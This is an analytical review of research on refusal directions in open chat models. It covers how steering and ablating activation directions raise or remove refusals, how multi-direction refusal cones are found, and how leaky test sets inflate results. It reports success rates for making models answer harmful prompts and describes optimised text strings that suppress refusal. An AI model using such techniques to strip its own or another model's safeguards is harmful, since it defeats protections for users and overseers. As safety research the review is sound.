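Joad and colleagues added each direction to the model's activations while it processed 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the benign ones. Ten of the eleven directions made Llama refuse at least 85% of each. The direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the benign ones.

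The team describes steering as a single control knob because turning it up increases both correct refusals and over-refusals with every direction. At the highest strength, the directions are almost certain to give similar results, because a model that refuses everything will do so whichever direction is used. At a moderate strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of the benign prompts, while the seven safety directions made it refuse 56% to 82%.

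The starting point of these curves is uncertain. The team chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, but at the weakest steering strength, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the benign prompts. A vector that causes refusals should not roughly halve the rate, so the true starting rate was probably below 50%. For Llama, the team reports unsteered refusal rates of 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for benign ones, although the test set supposedly had the same balance. The increase from one steering strength to the next is therefore better evidence than the increase from the stated baseline.

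Qwen is an exception. The team steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, Qwen stopped refusing 60% of those harmful prompts.

The same experiment showed that directions affect the reason a model gives for refusing. When the team steered Gemma with the directions for humanizing and unsupported requests, it cited its limits as an AI in all its refusals. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the harmful request as unclear in 76% of refusals. The safety directions mostly produced objections about harm or ethics. Llama's reasons followed the directions less closely, and even the humanizing direction most often led it to cite safety.

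Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ran the experiment in reverse on the same Gemma model. They used ten prompts about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which it normally declines by describing itself as an AI. Adding a direction computed from harmful requests raised its use of words about danger and illegality from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size left the rate at 2.2 or below. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. The change appeared on all ten prompts, though that is a small sample.

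### Ablation transfers unevenly

To test ablation, Joad and colleagues pooled test prompts from all eleven categories, left out any used to compute a direction, and kept those that the model normally refuses. They then removed one direction at a time and counted how many responses WildGuard no longer classified as refusals, though these responses weren't necessarily useful answers.

On Gemma, the best of the eleven single-category directions flipped about 14% of 227 refusals, and the other ten flipped 3% or less. On Qwen 7B, the XSTest direction flipped about 92% of 232 refusals. The main ablation table gives 73.5% for that direction, and it is unclear why the two figures differ, but both are far higher than the figure for any single-category direction on Gemma. Two other safety directions flipped 48% and 60% on Qwen 7B, and the rest flipped 13% or less.

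Why would steering succeed with nearly every direction when ablation fails with most? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose refusal depends on one unit vector s, and a category's unit direction v has cosine c with it. Adding αv moves an activation by αc along s. If c is 0.5, half of the push is wasted, and doubling α makes up for it. Ablating v, however, removes only a fraction c² of a vector that lies along s:

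component left along s = 1 − c²

A direction found on one kind of request can be good enough for steering on another kind and still be nearly useless for ablation. Steering can compensate for a poor match by adding more of the direction, but ablation has no strength to increase. If the refusal directions for the two kinds of request have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating one leaves 75% of the other's squared length, and even a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19%.

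This also explains why the eleven directions seem interchangeable when tested only by steering, while most of them seem to have little to do with refusal when tested only by ablation.

In Gemma, the directions for professional advice and incomplete requests seem to be ineffective for ablation at the chosen layer and position, whatever the category of the test prompt. Neither flipped any of the 227 refusals, 64 of which were refusals of incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing requests. If the direction for incomplete requests worked only on its own category, it should have flipped at least some of those 64, so the results don't simply show a failure to transfer.

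The results for Llama are harder to interpret because the team tested it on 256 prompts that a Qwen model had refused. Llama may have answered some of them before any intervention, and those would count as flipped. Every direction scored at least 14%, and prompts that Llama already answered could account for most of that 14%. The best single-category direction scored 40%.

In the Qwen models, safety directions worked better on non-safety refusals than non-safety directions did on safety refusals. On Qwen 7B, the XSTest direction flipped 81% of the non-safety refusals, the direction for CoCoNot's harmful requests flipped 34%, and the crime direction flipped 30%. The four non-safety directions flipped less than 1% of the safety refusals, but they were weak in general, since they also flipped less than 7% of the non-safety refusals.

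Son and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without ablation. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their answerable partners also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on the knowledge cases classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

### Do mixed prompts fix the problem?

If a narrow prompt set produces a narrow direction, mixing the categories should help. A difference in means from a balanced mixture is roughly the average of the category directions, as in the earlier two-cluster example. On Gemma, the average of the eleven unit vectors has a mean cosine of 0.77 with them, while the mean cosine between two different categories is 0.55. By the formula above, ablating the average would remove 59% of a typical category's direction, while ablating another category's direction would remove 31%.

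Joad and colleagues built mixed sets by drawing three refused prompts from each category, 33 in all. They made five random draws for each model, then repeated this with five prompts per category. The table shows the percentage of refusals that flipped over the whole test pool. The two single-category averages come from the team's results for the eleven directions.

| Refused prompts used for the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
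|---|---|---|---|
| One category, average of 11 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 2.2 |
| One category, best of 11 | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| Three from each category, average of 5 draws | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Three from each category, best of 5 draws | 63.8 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Five from each category, average of 5 draws | 27.0 | 29.6 | 43.3 |
| Last row of the main ablation table | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The detailed results in the appendix do not support the main ablation table's label for the last row, which describes the direction as coming from mixed sources and suggests that a broad set of prompts is enough to make ablation work. The 33-prompt mixed sets average 35.0%, 37.9% and 45.8%, while the values in the main table match the best results among several prompt sets that the team selected in different ways.

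The 87.1% for Qwen 7B comes from a curated set taken entirely from WildGuardMix, so it isn't a result for a mixed-source direction. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five draws under a different rule, which put further conditions on the prompts. Picking the best draw exaggerates the results a little, since the averages under that rule were 65.5% for Llama and 78.9% for Gemma. Picking the best rule for each model matters more, because the rule that did best on Llama and Gemma averaged only 51.4% on Qwen 7B.

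Using prompts from a mix of categories to find the direction seems to help on average. In all three models, the average mixed set did better than the average single category, by a wide margin on Gemma. On Qwen 7B and Llama, though, the average mixed set did worse than the best single category. Adding more prompts from every category lowered the average in all three models.

The variation between draws is the clearest evidence that breadth is only part of the explanation. On Qwen 7B, the share of refusals flipped ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% across the five 33-prompt sets. All five covered the same eleven categories in the same proportions and used the same benign prompts, so the 47-point range must come from the particular prompts in each draw.

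The contrast is even sharper on Gemma, where the ordinary WildGuardMix direction flipped 1.8% of refusals and the direction from the curated WildGuardMix set flipped 75.8%. Each direction came from 32 refused and 32 benign prompts in that collection. The curated set is a counterexample to the team's claim that only prompts from diverse sources work on Gemma. Since random samples of WildGuardMix give directions with pairwise cosines of about 0.98, either the curated prompts produce an unusual direction or ablation on Gemma is extremely sensitive to small changes in angle. Measuring the cosine between the ordinary and curated directions would help decide which.

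The benign prompts could also be responsible. The mixed sets and the sets with further selection all used the 32 benign prompts from the curated set, while the single-category directions used other benign prompts. Comparing one category with many therefore changes both the harmful and the benign prompts. Pairing each single category with the curated benign prompts would separate the two effects without requiring new test prompts.

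Close matching between harmful and benign prompts is not a sufficient explanation either. The XSTest direction, which comes from closely matched prompts, was the best of the eleven on Qwen 7B but flipped only 1.3% on Gemma.

### Refusals that remain

Joad and colleagues also removed a single direction derived from safety requests and tested Gemma on 47 prompts per category that it normally refuses. Gemma still refused zero to seven of the 47 prompts in each safety category. In the non-safety categories, it still refused 16 of the incomplete requests (34%) and 21 each of the unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing requests (45%).

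The team concludes that these remaining refusals involve other directions, but some of them probably occur because the model can't comply. If a user asks a model to correct an essay and attaches none, the model can only ask for the essay or invent one, whatever researchers do to its activations. WildGuard tends to count such requests for clarification as refusals.

That explanation fits incomplete requests best and humanizing ones worst, since a model can easily play along with a question about its childhood. Gemma refused all 47 humanizing requests before ablation and still refused 21 of them (45%) afterwards, so the safety direction only partly controls that behaviour.

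How much a direction influences other kinds of refusal depends on the test. In the pooled experiment, the direction from the curated WildGuardMix prompts flipped 96% of Gemma's safety refusals but only 25% of its non-safety ones. On Qwen 7B, the direction from the same prompt set flipped 92% and 76%, so the two kinds of refusal are much less separate in that model.

The separate results for Llama and Qwen are flawed because the team selected the 47 prompts in each category based on Gemma's behaviour and reused them for the other models. A low rate of remaining refusals could therefore mean that Llama or Qwen never refused those prompts, even before ablation. A high rate is more informative. After ablation, Llama still refused 49% of the indeterminate requests and 43% of CoCoNot's harmful ones, so its remaining refusals do not split clearly between safety and non-safety requests.

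Khindkar and Povarova found a similar separation in Gemma by removing groups of sparse-autoencoder features instead of whole directions. After they removed the features tied to harmful content, Gemma refused 55% of harmful prompts, down from 100%, but still refused every question about itself. When they instead removed the features tied to questions about the model, it refused 35% of those questions and still refused 95% of harmful prompts. They used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category. They found that removing the features tied to questions about the model mostly replaced flat refusals with evasive answers, so the fall to 35% overstates how much more the model disclosed.

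A direction found on harmful requests may also only partly control mistaken refusals of harmless tasks. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. Ablating a direction found on harmful requests reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but reduced its refusals of the harmless tasks by less. The direction for the mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests and varied from task to task.

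### Scope, and what narrow prompts hide

These experiments support the claim that one direction can work across many types of harm, but not across every kind of refusal. In Gemma, one direction can account for nearly all refusals across seven safety categories, including hate speech, crime and professional advice, but for a much smaller share of refusals over missing information or abilities. Wang and colleagues report a related limit for steering in a Llama and a Qwen model, where even five directions together failed to capture refusal in general, non-safety contexts.

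Narrow extraction sets mostly understate what one direction can do. On Gemma, the best of the eleven single-category directions flips 14%, but ablating a direction from 32 other prompts flips 76%. A researcher who tried only the eleven would conclude that no single direction controls refusal in Gemma. Joad and colleagues conclude something similar, calling the weak results strong evidence that refusal involves many directions. But those results don't show that an effective direction doesn't exist, only that most of these prompt sets did not yield one.

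The same data can also make the method look more dependable than it is. The best result from several prompt sets is legitimate evidence that a single direction with that effect exists, but it is a poor guide to what researchers should expect from the next set of 32 prompts they collect. On Qwen 7B, a mixed set chosen at random might flip a sixth of refusals or nearly two-thirds.

Both conclusions depend on using the same layer and position for every prompt set. On Qwen 7B, the team picked the layer by comparing several, and a choice that works for one set may not work for another. If the team had chosen the best layer and position for each of the eleven sets using separate validation prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, some of the directions that failed on Gemma might have worked.

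## Are there several refusal directions, and did varied prompts reveal them?

A difference in means gives one vector per layer and token position, however varied the prompts are, so it cannot test uniqueness, the claim that only one refusal direction exists. Testing that requires a search for other directions that also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found many. They also used more varied prompts than Arditi and colleagues, so the extra directions could have come from the prompts or from the new search method.

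### Searching for a direction

The team first defined what a vector must do to count as a refusal direction. It needs two properties:

- **Monotonic scaling:** the more of the vector researchers add to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- **Surgical ablation:** ablating the vector makes the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, but leaves its behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged.

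These are close to the sufficiency and necessity tests, with the extra demand that ablation should do little else.

The search starts from a random vector and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the vector to reduce a number called the loss. The language model stays fixed. The loss has three terms. The first is low if the model gives a preset compliant answer to each harmful prompt when the vector is ablated. The second is low if the model gives a preset refusal to each harmless prompt when the vector is added. The third penalises any change that ablation makes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

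The first two terms have different effects. When the team dropped the first term and trained a vector for Llama 3 8B only to cause refusals, ablating that vector produced harmful answers about 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% when they used both terms. This is another direction that works well for steering but poorly for ablation.

The search still depends on the older method for its target answers and refusals, which Wollschläger and colleagues produced by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. The search therefore learned to reproduce behaviour that this direction had already caused. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

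They took harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a large benchmark that combines many sources, and harmless ones from Alpaca. They used at most 256 harmful prompts from each source and 1,312 in total, so the harmful prompts came from at least six sources and none supplied more than a fifth. They also computed the ordinary difference in means from this larger set. The table shows their ablation results averaged over the seven models. Each success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, as scored by a judge model trained for StrongREJECT.

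| Test set | No intervention | Difference in means | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 4.1 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.3 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| SORRY-Bench | 14.1 | 66.2 | 65.3 |

The difference in means ended refusals as well as the direction found by the search. A single direction from varied prompts therefore ends most refusals in these models, which supports the claim that such a direction exists, using a better extraction set than the original study had. The direction from the search had smaller side effects. Ablating it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 points for the difference in means.

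### Concept cones

The team then searched for whole regions in which every vector has both properties. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N. The region contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_Nb_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues call such a region a concept cone. They computed the loss both for the N vectors at its edges and for random vectors inside it, then checked each finished cone by sampling 256 vectors and ablating them one at a time.

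They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Success declined gradually as they added dimensions, so five is not a sharp limit. The weakest vectors in the cone became much less effective, and did so sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, they deteriorated markedly at five dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model supported larger cones than the 1.5-billion one. The team suggests that its wider residual stream, with 5,120 coordinates instead of 1,536, has room for more directions that affect refusal. A wider stream also gives the search more numbers to adjust, so the trend may partly reflect an easier search.

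An example with invented numbers shows how a cone could arise. Suppose harmful prompts activate three perpendicular signals at strength 3 each, harmless prompts activate none, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 7. A harmful prompt has the activation (3, 3, 3) and a total of 9. Ablating a unit vector u = (u₁, u₂, u₃) lowers the total by

3(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)²

If no coordinate of u is negative, this reduction is at least 3, so the total drops to 6 or less and the model answers. Adding enough of u to a harmless prompt pushes its total above 7, so the model refuses. Every vector in the three-dimensional cone therefore passes both tests. The reduction is 9 at the centre of the cone but only 3 at its edges. With N equal signals, ablating an edge vector removes 1/N of the total, so ablating edge vectors should have less effect as the dimension grows, as it did in the experiments.

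Yet the model in this example makes a single decision based on one total, which is measured along the direction (1, 1, 1). A cone contains many vectors that can control refusal, but the model may still have only one mechanism for refusing.

### Representational independence

Ablating one direction can weaken another even when the two are perpendicular. The activation's component along the second direction is guaranteed to stay unchanged only at the point of ablation. If a later layer reads the component along one direction, v, and writes its result along a perpendicular one, r, then ablating v also weakens the component along r after that layer.

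Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn. Ablating either one made the other appear less strongly in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other at any layer considered. They added a loss term that penalises such changes over the first 90% of layers, and searched for directions independent of the difference in means and of one another.

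The researchers found several independent refusal directions, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. Results varied so much between runs that they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. The first independent direction had a success rate of about 36%, whereas the difference-in-means direction reached at least 53% in every model. All the independent directions still did clearly better than random vectors.

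In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose steadily as the team ablated more of these directions together, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. The team concludes that the independent directions correspond to distinct mechanisms.

The three-signal example would produce the same pattern. Ablating one, two and three signals lowers the total from 9 to 6, 3 and 0, so the model keeps refusing prompts with a higher starting total until more signals are ablated. Ablating one signal also leaves the strength of the others unchanged, even though the model makes only one decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that the model has several separate ways of deciding to refuse.

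The team also tested whether ordinary input can affect these directions, since a vector that no text activates would reveal little about normal behaviour. They added strings of text to harmful prompts and optimised the strings both to make the model comply and to suppress the first independent direction. The strings did suppress it, which shows that text can affect the direction, and the model complied 36% of the time. But because the strings were also optimised directly for compliance, the result can't show that suppressing the direction made the model comply.

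### Why one direction can be enough

In the three-signal example, two researchers could each find a different signal that passes both tests. Both would be right that a refusal direction exists, but wrong to call theirs the only one. The results of Arditi and colleagues fit with the cones in the same way, because they found a refusal direction but not the only one.

One direction is enough here because the model refuses only when the signals add up to nearly the full total. Suppose the model instead refuses if any one signal exceeds 1.5, and three requests each activate a different signal, giving activations of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The difference in means is then (1, 1, 1). Ablating it turns the first activation into (2, −1, −1), so the model still refuses that request. In a model like this, ablating a single direction cannot stop refusal across the full range of requests, because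 the direction would need at least half of its squared length along each of the three signals, which is impossible.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that ablating several directions in Qwen 3 8B suppressed refusal more than ablating one. Its method fits a classifier to the activations and extracts the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The success rate on HarmBench was 20% after ablating one of these directions, 62% after ablating three and 73% after ablating five. Ablating only the difference-in-means direction gave 7%.

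However, the study is only weak evidence against the existence of a single refusal direction, because it chose layers by how well a classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts there, not by how ablation changed the model's behaviour. A better choice of layer might have produced a more effective single direction. Steering with the second direction caused refusals on some harmless prompts but soon made the output incoherent, and steering with the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. These extra directions help to remove refusals but mostly fail to cause them, so they are not refusal directions by Wollschläger and colleagues' definition.

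In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) also found several effective directions by clustering the activations of harmful prompts. These directions were closely related to one another rather than perpendicular.

### Is there a shared core of latents?

Researchers can also look for the parts of refusal by taking activations apart. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of active components, called latents, each with its own direction in the residual stream. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues applied existing autoencoders with 16,384 latents to three layers of Gemma 2 9B, at the token just before the model's reply. For each of their eleven categories of refusal, they scored every latent by

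share of refused prompts on which it is active − share of answered benign prompts on which it is active

They averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring latents in a category and steered the model with the average. This raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, as the ordinary directions had. Randomly chosen latents had a much weaker effect.

The team then listed the top 1,000 latents for each category. Between 878 and 893 latents, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal uses a core of latents shared by every category, plus others tied to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers or brief statements that the model doesn't understand. On this account, steering with different directions has similar effects because all the directions draw on the shared core.

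The overlap is far above chance, since two random lists of 1,000 would share only about 61 latents. But chance is too easy a standard, and there are good reasons to doubt that lists this long identify a core:

- Khindkar and Povarova, who used an autoencoder of the same size at layer 20 of this model, give the average number of latents active at once as about 91. A list of 1,000 is eleven times as long, so most of its members are inactive on any given prompt.
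- The overlap barely depends on how similar the categories are. At layer 20, the directions for XSTest and for incomplete requests have a cosine similarity of −0.06, yet their lists share 849 latents. The directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine of 0.92, and their lists share 951.
- When Joad and colleagues chose how many latents to steer with, results were best at about ten, and they describe the latents added beyond that as noisy.

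Tied scores could explain much of the overlap. A latent that is never active on either group of prompts scores exactly zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents in a category have positive scores, latents that score zero fill the rest of the list, and sorting tied latents by index number would put many of the same ones in every category's list. Joad and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 scores were above zero, so we can't tell how much ties contributed. They could check by comparing much shorter lists, or by making a list for a contrast unrelated to refusal, such as benign questions on two topics. If that list also shared more than 800 latents with the others, the overlap would have little to do with refusal.

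Their analysis of the top ten latents is more informative. They had GPT-4 label latents based on the prompts that activated them most. They list seven latents that recur across the data and 13 that are specific to a subcategory. The specific ones include latents for stock tips and for requests to draw pictures, which fits the idea of a tail. The labels for the shared latents are less stable. GPT-4 labelled one of them as requests for harmful public messages when it saw the pooled data, but as requests for unsupported media when it saw only CoCoNot. That latent may respond to something both kinds of request share, such as a demand to produce a piece of work, rather than to a reason for refusing.

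The ablation results from mixed prompts are better evidence that different refusals share a component, because they show a change in behaviour. A comparable test here would be to switch off only the latents common to all eleven lists and check whether refusals fall in every category.

### Two category directions in Gemma

In November 2026, Khindkar and Povarova reported that the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B contains parts aligned with different categories. They trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary factual questions, and another to separate questions about the model itself from the same factual questions. Each classifier gives a direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the cosine similarity was 0.28.

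Khindkar and Povarova also computed the usual difference in means between the harmful requests and the factual questions. Its cosine similarity was 0.68 with the harmful-request direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction. They interpret the difference in means as a mixture of such components, but the results only partly support this. The harmful-request direction alone accounts for 46% of the squared length of the difference in means, and the two directions together account for 47%. The self-reference direction therefore adds almost nothing, as one would expect, because none of the prompts used to compute the difference in means were about the model. More than half of the squared length lies outside both directions.

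The directions are also uncertain because each classifier had only ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where many different boundaries can separate so few points perfectly. The researchers acknowledge this and rely instead on their interventions, in which removing the features tied to one category left refusals in the other mostly intact.

They repeated those interventions at three depths, scoring compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the harmful-request features had almost no effect on harmful requests at layer 9, but raised compliance with them by 0.85 points at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. The self-reference features had a smaller effect on their own category, but it was already present at layer 9. Khindkar and Povarova take these differences across layers as evidence for two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage.

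But at layer 31, removing the harmful-request features also raised compliance with questions about the model, by 0.65 points. A shared late stage would produce this spillover. The self-reference effect at layer 20 was only 0.20 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, so it is hard to tell how that effect changes across layers. The selective effects at layer 20 support separate signals for the two categories, but it is unclear whether those signals merge later.

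### Varied prompts or a different search?

The available evidence suggests that the search method, more than the prompts, revealed the extra directions. Wollschläger and colleagues also computed the difference in means from the same varied prompts and still got one vector for each layer and position. In Khindkar and Povarova's results, a classifier and a difference in means computed from the same 20 prompts gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.68, so the method can matter even when the prompts are fixed. Having so few prompts may explain some of that difference.

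*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* comes closer to a direct test because it ran the cone search on AdvBench and Alpaca. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate was 67% after ablating one direction from this search and 72% after ablating three or five, a gain no larger than the reported uncertainty. In Qwen 3 8B, the rate rose from 23% with one direction to 34% with five. The search can therefore find several useful directions even in a repetitive collection. But the study ablated the directions together, and in a cone each must work alone. The method the paper proposes did better than the cone search in Qwen 3 8B, but it used a different extraction set of 720 matched pairs in several languages, so the comparison again can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the method.

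Varied prompts could also make cones smaller, because the search accepts any vector that works on its training prompts. If those prompts all concern fraud, a vector that affects only refusals about fraud will pass. Adding prompts about violence would rule that vector out. Narrow prompts could therefore produce a larger cone, with some directions that fail on other topics. The cones from SALAD-Bench had to work across a broader set of prompts, so narrow prompts probably don't explain them.

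A crossed experiment would separate the effect of the method from that of the prompts. Researchers would take a narrow extraction set and a varied one of equal size, apply both the difference in means and the cone search to each, and test all four results on the same varied prompts. For prompts that appear in both sets, the two cone searches would need the same compliant answers and refusals as targets. Researchers would generate the remaining targets with one fixed direction, so that the way the targets were made did not also differ between the sets. If both sets gave cones of similar dimension that worked equally well on the test prompts, the method would be responsible. If only the varied set gave a large cone that worked on them, the prompts would matter too.

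Even a very varied set of prompts might not single out one direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that vectors pointing in different directions had equivalent effects across diverse groups of prompts. The study tested only steering, and on traits other than refusal, so it is indirect evidence about refusal.

The number of directions may also depend on how developers trained the model. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, and traced its low-dimensional refusal to training examples in which refusals repeatedly opened with the same words. This repetition concentrates the training updates in a few directions. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings could spread the changes over more directions and make refusals harder to remove by ablation. If this holds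 in larger models, researchers could find different numbers of refusal directions in two models even when they use the same prompts and search method.

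## Can a repetitive test set make ablation look more complete than it is?

Researchers test whether one direction or several control refusal by intervening on a direction and counting the refusals that remain. This count can overstate ablation's effect if the test prompts closely resemble the prompts used to extract the direction, or if the judge misclassifies other kinds of response as compliance.

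### Near-copies on both sides of a split

A test set should show whether a direction works on new requests, but a test prompt that nearly copies an extraction prompt isn't really new. This problem is usually called leakage. A test with a lot of leakage mostly measures how well a method handles near copies of the prompts used to extract the direction.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) randomly split AdvBench into 416 prompts for computing the harmful average and 104 for testing. Their method rotates activations within a fixed plane that contains the refusal direction, so they can weaken or strengthen refusal gradually. As they changed the angle, six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families moved from refusing to complying and back, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B.

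Suppose a test prompt has one near-copy, or twin, elsewhere in AdvBench. Of the other 519 prompts, 416 are in the extraction set, so the chance that the twin is among them is 416/519, or about 80%. If the test prompt has two twins, the chance that at least one is in the extraction set is

1 − (103/519) × (102/518) ≈ 96%

Golchin and Wetter found that about 45% of AdvBench's prompts have a match at a similarity of 0.95. A random test set of 104 should therefore contain about 47 such prompts, and at least 37 of them should have a match in the extraction set. At a similarity of 0.85, the expected number rises to at least 74 of the 104.

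These figures show only a risk of error. To measure any error, researchers would have to score the test prompts that have twins separately from those that don't. Leakage can't explain the whole effect, because rotating activations in a random plane did little or nothing to refusals in five of the six models.

A single twin should matter very little, because a difference in means cannot memorise individual prompts as a large trained network can. Each prompt contributes 1/416 of the harmful average. Even if a prompt's activation differs from that average by a vector as long as r, having its twin in the extraction set shifts r by only about 0.24% of r's length.

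Large groups are a more serious problem, because a random split gives both sets the same mix of topics. In the earlier example with two topics, 90% of the extraction prompts concerned topic A, and ablation ended refusals on A but not on B. About 90% of the test prompts would also concern topic A, so the measured success rate would be about 90%. If the test set had equal numbers of prompts on each topic, the success rate for the same direction would be 50%.

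### Stricter ways to separate the prompts

The simplest precaution is to remove test prompts that also appear in the extraction set. Arditi and colleagues did this but give no similarity threshold. If they removed only identical instructions, a prompt that differed by one word would have stayed in. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise reports that its pooled test set shares no prompts with any set used to compute a direction.

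A stricter filter looks for shared runs of words. Chang and colleagues used one to remove test prompts that overlapped with their models' training data, but the same method would work for an extraction set. They dropped a prompt if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training message, and they checked prompts too short to contain such a run for exact matches. Some prompts placed a harmful request inside a reusable jailbreak template. If one of these failed the check, they dropped every prompt with that template, which removed 18 of 114 templates. The filters and the removal of two duplicates reduced the collection from 6,532 prompts to 6,290.

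This method works less well on short commands like those in AdvBench. Every eight-token run in a 12-token prompt includes tokens 5 to 8, so if two such prompts differ only in token 6, they share no run and the filter treats them as unrelated. The filter can also be too strict. Chang and colleagues found that it matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones.

A filter based on sentence embeddings can catch both small edits and complete rewordings. But it needs a threshold, and a prompt whose similarity falls just below it stays in the test set. Researchers can instead put each group of similar prompts entirely in the extraction set or entirely in the test set, as in the split by topic described earlier. If they used the 207 groups that Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench and reserved a fifth for testing, the test set would contain about 41 groups. No test prompt would then have a match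 above the grouping threshold in the extraction set.

Splitting by group doesn't remove what the whole collection shares, so a direction that depends on AdvBench's command form or crime vocabulary would pass the test but might fail on ordinary questions. Testing on prompts from another source is a stronger check if researchers also remove near-copies across the two sources. Chang and colleagues did both in the ablation experiment described earlier.

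### How independent is JailbreakBench?

JailbreakBench is a common choice for testing directions computed from older collections, but it is only partly a separate source. In the original study, every set of harmful prompts had some connection to another:

| Use in the original study | Source of the harmful prompts | Connection to the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the averages | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 | HarmBench later absorbed the TDC2023 prompts |
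| Choosing a direction | HarmBench's validation prompts | Same benchmark as the second test |
| Main test | JailbreakBench | 18 prompts from AdvBench, 27 from TDC2023 or HarmBench |
| Second test | 159 standard HarmBench prompts | Same benchmark as the validation prompts |

Chao and colleagues use one label for the 27 prompts from TDC2023 and HarmBench, so readers can't tell from the label how many share a source with the extraction set and how many with the validation set. If ablation ended refusals on 95% of the 45 older prompts and 80% of the 55 original ones, the overall score would be about 87%, seven points higher than the score on the original prompts alone. Vu and Nguyen's test set wouldn't allow this comparison, because all of its prompts come from AdvBench.

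Chao and colleagues broke down the results of three jailbreak methods by prompt source. Success rates were fairly consistent across sources, but in many cases they were lower on the original prompts, which the team wrote partly to fill gaps in older collections. Those collections had plenty of requests about malware and hacking but few about subjects such as government decision-making. The researchers think this difference in subjects probably explains the lower rates. A similar breakdown for ablation would therefore need to compare prompts from different sources within the same subject. Otherwise, a lower score on the original prompts could be due to their subjects rather than their independence from AdvBench.

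Using several benchmarks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the benchmarks also share prompts. If a direction works on both StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, a small part of that agreement comes from the prompts that each took from AdvBench. Researchers could make the test stricter by removing those prompts, which would still leave 288 from StrongREJECT and 82 from JailbreakBench.

### Duplicates make a result look too certain

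Repetition within a test set is also a problem, even if none of its prompts resemble the extraction set. As in the extraction set, a group of near-copies is equivalent to fewer independent prompts than it contains, and the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't account for this.

Suppose a model stops refusing 80 of 100 test prompts after ablation. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is

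√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The 95% confidence interval is then about 72% to 88%. Now suppose the 100 prompts are really 25 groups of four near-copies, and the model always gives all four the same kind of response. The test then contains only 25 independent results, of which 20 are successes:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08

The interval widens to about 64–96%. If prompts within a group usually but not always get the same response, the correct interval is wider than the original but narrower than this one. With a within-group correlation of 0.8, the 100 prompts provide about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the interval is about 66–94%.

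The difference matters especially when researchers claim that ablation removes refusal completely. If a model refuses none of 100 independent prompts, they can be 95% confident that its true refusal rate is below about 3%. If the 100 prompts are 25 groups of identical cases, the same result rules out only rates above about 11%.

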